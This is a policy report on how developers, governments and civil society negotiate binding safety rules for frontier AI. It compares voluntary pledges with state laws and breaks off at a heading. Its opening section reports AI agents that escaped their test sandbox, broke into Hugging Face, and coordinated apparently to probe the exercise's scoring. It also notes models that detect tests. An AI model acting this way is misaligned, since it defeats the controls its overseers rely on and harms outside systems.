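# Negotiating binding safety rules for frontier AI: developers, governments and civil society

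## What does it mean to negotiate AI safety rules, and who are the parties?

When developers, governments and civil society negotiate AI safety rules, they bargain with one another to settle the rules for the most capable AI systems. Developers are the companies that train these systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Civil society means organisations outside government and business, including unions, consumer groups, research bodies and campaigns. So far, developers have mostly written their own safety policies, and a few legislatures have begun to turn parts of those policies into law.

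Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with those about to surpass them. Companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) defined it as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. That comparison is enough for a pledge, but a statute needs a threshold that a company can check before it starts training. *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training computation, with a yearly review because any fixed number becomes outdated.

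*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. Proposals for frontier safety rules mostly address misuse and malfunction. California's legislators specified the danger as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

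Loss of control became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on hacking exercises. The models ran as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) under controls that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got around the controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and some 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the exercise's scoring software worked.

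### Four degrees of participation

An organisation that does not make the rules can take part to four degrees: the rule-maker can inform it, consult it, negotiate with it, or give it a vote or a veto. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) began the practice of grading participation by power, with eight rungs from manipulation up to citizen control. Arnstein had advised the US government on residents' involvement in Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2, 2022) instead grades the promises that officials make to the public. At the highest level, they promise to implement whatever the public decides.

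Take one proposed rule: before a developer releases a new frontier model, an outside auditor must examine it.

A consumer group at the lowest degree is told what others have decided. California's law gives the public roughly this much. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk. A developer whose own safety framework promises no outside evaluation can report that none took place and still comply. Nobody can bargain well without such information, but in Arnstein's account those who receive it have no channel for reply.

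Consultation also lets the public reply. An agency might publish a draft audit rule, hear a group object that the auditor should see the training data as well as the finished model, and then decide as it likes. IAP2's promise at this level is to listen, acknowledge concerns and explain how public input influenced the decision. Consultation can change plans. Arnstein describes planners in Denver who wanted to teach poor residents to avoid overpriced local shops, until the residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead, though nothing had obliged the planners to listen.

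In a negotiation, the rule-maker needs the other side's agreement, so the two sides bargain over terms such as who picks the auditor, who pays, whether a bad finding delays the release, and how much the public gets to read. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the evaluator METR has listed what outsiders need to investigate an incident: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches across the training data. Negotiations over an audit before release would cover much the same items. A developer might agree to provide transcripts and interviews in return for confidentiality, but withhold the training data as a trade secret. Arnstein describes a real partnership as one in which no party can change the ground rules alone once they have been set through give and take.

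A group with a vote or a veto helps make the decision itself. It might, for example, have seats on a standing board that adopts audit rules. In Philadelphia, one of Arnstein's examples, a residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the local Model Cities committee, so the other six members could outvote it. Its stronger power was that the committee could not send a plan to the city council without first negotiating away any differences with the residents, though federal law left the final decision to the council. The effect of a veto depends on what it covers. An auditor who can veto releases can stop a dangerous model, but giving a developer a veto over the audit rule lets it prevent audits altogether.

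The Philadelphia residents drew their influence from their seats, an organised neighbourhood and more than $20,000 a month to pay their leaders and hire their own planners. They got the seats by threatening to protest against the city's application for federal money. Arnstein counted only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities that shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those the residents had forced the city to do so. Arnstein favoured citizen power and meant the ladder to provoke, so the count deserves some caution. But advice written for organisations also suggests that public pressure matters. Sandman (1995), in *The Ladder of Citizen Participation*, tells organisations to stay as low on the ladder as they can, and to climb only when they need input or want to head off outrage.

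### The parties and what each can withhold

If power-holders share power mainly under pressure, each party's leverage depends on what it can refuse to give.

Developers want one set of rules rather than many. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to splinter, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body (Brookings, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, 2026). Some developers also want help slowing down. In September Amodei called for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance until safety work catches up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined the call the same day. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that rivals who agree on such limits among themselves risk breaking competition law.

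Developers can withhold compliance and, less visibly, expertise and access. METR's investigation of the July break-in illustrates their control over access, even though OpenAI cooperated. The company let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited the team back twice to fill gaps. But it also chose the dates under examination, limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, and could redact almost any non-public information. The investigators stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls during drafting.

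Governments make the law and control access to their markets. They can fine a company, forbid a sale or attach conditions to it, and only they can give competitors legal protection to coordinate. Their aims conflict. California's SB 53 opens with the state's lead in AI and the benefits the legislature expects from it, and turns to catastrophic risk only afterward. Amodei's pacing proposal has to reconcile slower development with keeping the United States ahead of China, and an American government that adopted it would face the same problem. Governments also have too little information. California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so it made reporting compulsory.

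Civil society is the least uniform of the parties. A union worried about jobs and a research group worried about bioweapons may want quite different things from the same audit. Its leverage comes from public support, which elected governments need and companies like to claim, and from litigation where the law lets it sue, though often the law does not. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53's civil penalty, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025), so a campaign group that spots a breach has to persuade that office to act. The Philadelphia residents had stronger leverage because the city badly wanted to send an application. AI campaigners would have to find a similar moment, when a developer or a government needs their consent and cannot easily wait.

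AI workers, who build and test the models, can withhold their labour, and they learn of problems before anyone else does. On June 27, 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outsiders had no chance to disagree. Workers who disagree with such a decision need a safe way to say so, and SB 53 includes protections for whistleblowers. Workers have an awkward place in a negotiation because they are employed by one party and, once they unionise, belong to another.

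### Binding, enforceable, tripartite

A rule is binding when it creates a legal duty. It is enforceable when someone also has the right to act on a breach, a body decides the case, and the remedy penalizes the violator. The Seoul commitments are neither, so a company that ignores them breaks no law. A statute that required outside audits but let nobody take action against a developer that skipped one would be binding but unenforceable. SB 53 is both, because a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it or face the civil penalty. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability that can be monitored and enforced. However, the developer still writes the framework, so the duty may be undemanding even though it is enforceable.

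Pressure can also come from outside the law. Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Those who fall short face blacklisting in the financial markets, and few treat the standards as optional.

"Tripartite" means made by three sides with separate standing. The word comes from labour policy, where governments, employers and workers have worked this way for a century. For frontier AI, the three sides would be governments, developers and civil society. ITCILO's *Labour Administration and Social Dialogue*, a text from the International Labour Organization (ILO)'s training centre, uses "tripartite plus" for talks in which experts or civil society groups join the usual three. Tripartite bodies differ in their powers. According to the ILO's *Social Dialogue*, some only exchange information or give advice, while others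 can reach agreements that bind the parties.

The default outcome is what each party expects to happen if the negotiation fails. A developer that expects no law will concede little on audits, but one that expects a strict statute, or a different statute in every state, has a reason to compromise.

### Who should write the rules?

People who want legislatures to decide alone argue that legislators have the authority to do so because voters can remove them, whereas voters never elected the heads of AI companies. Altman made a version of this argument to the G7 leaders: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." A developer that negotiates as an equal gains a say over its own limits that few other regulated parties have. Legislators can learn what they need by consulting, as California plans to do when it reviews its definitions each year with input from academics, industry and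 open-source programmers. But AI changes faster than evidence about it accumulates. Bengio and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They add that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

That shortage of knowledge is the best argument for letting companies regulate themselves. Developers see failures first and can change their practice without waiting for legislation. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, most of them without a legal duty to do so. After the July break-in, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and brought in outside investigators. Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access,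 whatever its rivals do. But the June 27 alert counts against self-regulation, because OpenAI's staff saw it and misjudged it, and nobody outside the company was in a position to overrule them.

Supporters of negotiated rules think that neither governments nor companies can set them alone, because governments lack the knowledge and companies lack the authority. Brookings wants the G7 to accept the developers' offer of a standards body, provided that government and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. These standards would largely cover competition and access to computing power, so the argument applies to catastrophic risk only by extension. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors. Critics of negotiation fear that developers would use their role in it to keep the rules narrow. Brookings shares some of that fear and expects the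 companies to prefer purely technical standards that look like accountability but have little substance.

Much of this dispute depends on whether a government can get the knowledge without the developers' consent. Amodei's model for embedded evaluators is bank supervision, in which federal officials backed by legal powers work inside large banks with broad access to data and staff. A legislature would have less need to bargain if it gave AI inspectors similar powers and could find people skilled enough to use them. As long as access depends on an invitation, as METR's did in August 2026, developers can bargain with it.

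## What have developers and governments agreed so far, and does it bind anyone?

Since 2023, developers have reached four prominent safety agreements with governments: two at the White House, one at the AI Seoul Summit and one in Paris. None is legally binding, though California and other states have since made some similar commitments mandatory.

The agreements still differ in what they demand and in who could tell whether a company fell short. They can be compared on three dimensions that Abbott, Keohane and colleagues devised for agreements between states in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds its parties, from a statement of hopes up to a treaty duty. Precision is how exactly it specifies what they should do. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rules and settle disputes. The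 three can vary separately. For example, a developer might make a very precise promise to give a named auditor every new model thirty days before release, yet remain legally free to skip the audit.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* described them as non-binding and limited to future models more powerful than any then available. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it). They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated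 sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The pledges were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. They also promised to "not develop or deploy" models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, in the words of the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. None of the other three agreements includes such a promise. But each company sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk, so each decides when the promise applies.

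The companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several did, but according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the summit programme included no follow-up with the companies. The governments that had obtained the commitment missed an obvious chance to review the frameworks in public.

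### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

The fullest check on the 2023 commitments came from academics acting on their own initiative. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the commitments, and searched the companies' own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

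The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety that includes the companies closest to the frontier, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

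Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, a serious weakness because a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the sixteen companies got zero and none got full marks. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and its results section as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores reported for individual companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing non-public information with government, through memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The best average, 92.2% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%.

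These scores measure published evidence, which may differ from conduct. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company could guard its weights well, publish nothing about it and score zero. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure of security measures would weaken them, but point out that each indicator was documented by at least one company. The scores could also overstate good conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

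The scores also do not show that the pledges changed anything. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but the researchers attribute this to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their products can do. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, and the researchers suspect that the July signatories were already doing more of what the pledges required.

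Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* got a similar picture by asking the companies directly. On the first anniversary of the pledges, Heikkilä wrote to the seven original signatories, and six replied. Heikkilä found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and public reporting. Together, the two checks suggest that more than a year after nearly all the companies had signed, outsiders could confirm roughly half of what they had promised.

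Part of the problem was ambiguous wording, which was a main reason the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores. The companies had, for example, committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy. If two researchers with the same documents and rubric cannot agree on whether a company has complied, the company and its critics are unlikely to agree either. The White House had also set up no way to monitor the promises or tell the public about progress.

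### The White House accord

The Trump administration returned to voluntary agreements in 2026. An executive order of June 2 relied on a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier systems, which the administration at first kept confidential. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published on September 9, urged the President to release the text and develop it openly. The signatories objected to a confidential process that gave the federal government priority access to frontier models.

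Twenty days later the President signed a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and posted it on social media. Six executives signed with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures.

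The companies promise four layers of control:

1. Technical and operational controls watch each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
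3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Recent events shaped the clause on hacking. Half of the signatories had already had an incident of the kind they were promising to prevent. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own.

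The outside audit is the most substantial promise, since developers otherwise do much of their own safety testing. But the auditor assesses only whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what it intends, a developer with weak controls could pass as long as they work as designed.

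The accord also leaves open who picks the auditor and whether a bad finding delays a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings may fill the gaps, but the companies will be writing the standards they must meet.

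Signatories to the accord face no penalty if they do nothing. The companies do not have to publish the audits, and no civil society organisation signed. In one respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 promises, which included public reporting by companies on their models. Anyone scoring the new promises as Wang and colleagues scored the old ones would have less evidence to use.

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories committed themselves to the controls whether or not anyone required them, and wrote that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported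 that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

In November OpenAI and Anthropic accepted further commitments in Paris, while the accord's other four signatories did not. The accord does not require signatories to announce that they have hired an auditor or formed a board committee, so outsiders have no fixed date on which to ask why a company has not done so.

### The Paris Call

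On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries that signed (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia).

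The United States did not sign the declaration, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also attended. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Japan among the first governments to endorse the text, but Stanciuc's list and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both leave Japan out. The text remains open to new signatories.

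The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents itself as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting at Evian and the September call for control of frontier models. In it, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, but they agreed only to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

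In the Paris Call, developers agree to inform the public about the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, set up ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Unlike the White House accord, the Paris Call also includes commitments from governments. They plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisal, and they promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Clarifying liability would require legislation in many countries, and the leaders who signed cannot pass it by themselves.

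None of this is law. The Dutch foreign ministry published the text as a "diplomatic statement" (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, Government.nl, 2026). The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits. The missing limits may be the more serious weakness, because a developer could let outside experts test a model, publish alarming results in the agreed format and release the model anyway without breaking its promises about testing. At Seoul, companies had at least promised to stop at a threshold, though each chose its own.

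Global News reports that Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, thinks promises like those in the Paris Call will not work without regulators to follow up, because they have not worked before. Martin-Bariteau does not object to the contents of the Call. BetaKit also doubts how much the commitments can achieve without the United States and China.

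The repository partly addresses these criticisms. If developers publish test results in a standard form, outsiders will be able to compare models and notice when a company has published nothing, which was hard with the 2023 promises. That would make broken promises easier to spot, but it would not give anyone the power to act on them.

### The four agreements compared

| Agreement | Strength of obligation | Precision | Who judges compliance |
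|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No legal duty; meant to last until regulation arrived | Low: many promises too vague to check without further criteria | Nobody officially; Wang and colleagues did so on their own initiative |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No legal duty | Mixed: a document to publish by a set date, but each company defines unacceptable risk | Nobody officially |
| White House accord, 2026 | No legal duty; "morally binding", according to Trump | Mixed: four named layers of control, but no standard for how good the controls must be | Each company's external auditor and board committee, with no duty to publish |
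| Paris Call, 2026 | No legal duty for companies or governments | Mixed: specific about what to test and disclose, but no risk limits | Independent experts evaluate models; nobody rules on whether a signatory has kept its word |

The commitments are no more binding than they were three years ago, but outside oversight has increased slightly. In 2023 nobody was assigned to check anything, and by late 2026 developers had agreed to let outsiders examine their controls and models. Those outsiders can report a problem to the company or, under the Paris Call, perhaps to the public, but they have no authority to order the company to fix it.

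### The case for voluntary accords

Defenders of voluntary accords first point to their speed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described companies taking steps "now" while the administration worked on regulation. The 2026 accord came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face and dealt directly with that kind of incident, which few legislatures could have managed. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

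Voluntary commitments are also attractive because they are adaptable. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of them in other respects, acknowledge that companies can try different ways of meeting them and can aim for something other than minimizing legal risk. Governments with different legal systems can also support the same voluntary text. Such a text is less likely to entrench measures that do not work, a risk Bengio and colleagues raise.

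Supporters also see voluntary promises as a first draft of later laws. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety strongly backed the 2023 pledges and hoped they would lead to binding rules. A legislature can more easily defend a requirement if the companies have already said publicly that they can meet it.

The compliance record weakens the argument from speed. Companies signed quickly, but more than fifteen months later the September 2023 group had documented less than half of its promises. And if the best performers were mostly doing these things already, they could sign quickly because they had little to change. The accord may do better, since a company either has an outside auditor and a board committee or it doesn't. But the companies also pledged in 2023 to have outsiders test their models, and at the end of 2024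 only OpenAI and Anthropic could show testing that covered all the risks named in the pledge.

Adaptable commitments are less clear. They leave a company free to find a better method, but also to do only part of the work or do it where nobody can check. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. Companies can also choose which agreements to join. Google and Meta agreed at the White House to audits but stayed out of the Paris Call, which has a public repository, and nothing in either agreement can make them join.

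The hope that the 2023 voluntary pledges would serve as a first draft for law has held up best, because California and other states turned some of them into statutes. At the federal level, the Biden administration followed the pledges with an executive order on AI, which a later administration rescinded. Nobody withdrew the pledges, so in a sense they outlasted the order. But they were meant as a temporary measure until regulation arrived, and three years later the White House was collecting signatures for another voluntary text.

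Voluntary agreements could be much easier to check without becoming law. Wang and colleagues recommend that each promise state what evidence would show it has been kept, and that promises fit each company's role, since a chipmaker and a model developer pose different risks. They also suggest that each signatory report publicly after six months on what it has done. If the White House accord had included this provision, its six signatories' reports would be due by the end of March 2027.

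## What turns an agreement into a rule that can be enforced?

The legal routes to an enforceable rule differ in who can act on a breach, who decides the case, what the violator loses, and how easily a party can leave. Ease of leaving matters because a duty that a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient constrains the company very little. American law offers five main routes: laws against deception, contracts, settlements with a public enforcer, conditions on market access, and statutes.

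The White House accord's promise of an independent external auditor shows how an agreement differs from an enforceable rule. If one of the six signatories planned to finish its audit by June 30 and then skipped it, the accord itself would impose no consequence, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* points out.

### A public promise and the laws against deception

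American consumer law forbids businesses to mislead customers about things that matter to them. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce this law, and the Commission has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. If a developer claims on its website that an independent auditor tests its safety controls every year, then skips the audit and leaves the claim up, an attorney general can sue. A judge decides whether the claim was deceptive and can order the company to stop making it and sometimes to pay a fine.

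The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains a version of this ban for frontier AI. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A large developer that falsely claimed its bioweapon safeguards had been audited would probably break this rule, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

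Under deception law, a developer can be punished for falsely claiming to have had an audit, but not for skipping one. It can escape the duty by deleting the claim, and a cautious lawyer would advise against writing anything so specific at all. Promises about the future are even harder to enforce this way, because a company that sincerely meant to hire an auditor and later changed its mind has not clearly deceived anyone.

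### A contract with binding arbitration

A contract turns a promise into a legal duty. The audit clause might read: "Each party shall complete an audit by June 30 each year, using an auditor from the agreed list, and any party may take a missed audit to binding arbitration." If a developer skips the audit, another party can file a claim, and an arbitrator both sides have accepted decides it. The arbitrator can order the audit or award money, and courts generally enforce these decisions without hearing the case again. The loss from a missed audit is hard to prove, so the contract should fix a sum in advance. American courts will not enforce that sum if it looks like a punishment rather than an estimate of the loss.

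A contract binds only its parties, and only they can take a breach to arbitration, so much depends on who signs. Developers may hesitate to accuse a rival because they could be accused next. A union or research group that signs has less reason to hesitate, and unions took clothing brands to arbitration under the factory-safety accord in Bangladesh. A party can leave when the contract expires or by giving the required notice. A one-year notice period would stop a developer from leaving the week before its audit is due.

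On September 3, 2026, the legislators behind the three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to establish a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties can verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They want it alongside legislation because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. Their statement covers verification but no remedy, which the framework could supply if it were a contract.

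### A settlement with a public enforcer

A public enforcer can obtain commitments from a company in return for not opposing the company's plans. OpenAI made the best-known such agreement in October 2025. It had started as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". After more than a year of review, both offices let a revised plan go ahead on conditions.

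Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection listing the commitments OpenAI had made to obtain it, while California's attorney general signed an agreement with the company, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under the memorandum, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the for-profit's mission or control.

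Under the memorandum, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. The memorandum sets no penalties, so the attorney general would have to ask a judge to order compliance, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it defied the order. The attorney general also kept some leverage by making the state's non-objection conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it.

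These terms have had some effect. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. But OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee may block. They also don't know whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and the group found that OpenAI had not named one after ten months.

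The memorandum does not require the company to hire a safety auditor. If it did, the clause might read: "The company shall give the Attorney General an independent auditor's report on its safety controls by June 30 each year." If a developer skipped the audit, the Attorney General could take it to the court named in the agreement, and the developer could not withdraw from the agreement. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI also put the rule about directors and safety into the for-profit company's certificate of incorporation. The company cannot change that provision without the nonprofit's approval.

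Settlements have a narrow reach. OpenAI's settlement binds only OpenAI, and the attorneys general got it because the company's nonprofit parent needed them not to object to its restructuring. Most of OpenAI's rivals have no nonprofit parent to restructure. As with SB 53, campaign groups depend on the attorney general to act.

### A condition of market access

A government can also make the audit a condition of doing business: "No developer may offer a frontier model in this state without an auditor's report from the past twelve months on file." If no report is on file, the developer has no right to sell, and the regulator does not have to show that anyone lied or suffered harm. The developer can challenge the decision in court or leave the market. A government department that buys AI services can do something similar without a new statute by requiring the audit in the purchase contract and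 refusing to pay or renew if no report arrives.

Illinois has adopted a rule of this form, but it requires very little on safety. From January 1, 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, major owners and contacts. After notice and a hearing, the state's emergency management agency can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 for a full year, when the company earns more than $500 million. If legislators added the audit report to the required filing and let the agency suspend sales, the same section would become a serious safety condition.

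A suspension would also hurt the hospitals, businesses and public offices that use the model, so officials may hesitate to order one. The threat is most credible before a release, when nobody yet depends on the product.

### A statute that also binds companies that never signed

A legislature can impose an agreed duty on a whole class of companies, for example: "Every large frontier developer shall have an independent auditor test its safety controls by June 30 each year." Google and Meta cannot opt out of a statute as they could the Paris Call. Legislators can copy an agreed text into law or authorise an agency to adopt it as a regulation. A developer can then escape the duty only by stopping the activity the statute covers, winning in court, or persuading politicians to change the law.

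SB 53 partly followed this path by requiring the safety frameworks that the major developers were already publishing voluntarily. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and amounts for New York.

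| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure filing January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
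| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours when it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois also copies California's rule that a large developer must follow its own framework. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and the Illinois act, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Illinois act expressly bars private citizens from suing over violations.

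Legislators also bargain over a bill, which can weaken it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists changes to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic still supported the bill.

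*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's audit requirement, which Governor JB Pritzker signed into law on July 6, 2026, as the first of its kind in the country. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) calls it a significant new obligation. A developer that skips its 2028 audit would face a civil action by the attorney general and a fine based on the severity of the violation. But the penalty section provides only for fines, so it doesn't require the developer to complete the missed audit or delay its next release.

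### California's law on audit standards

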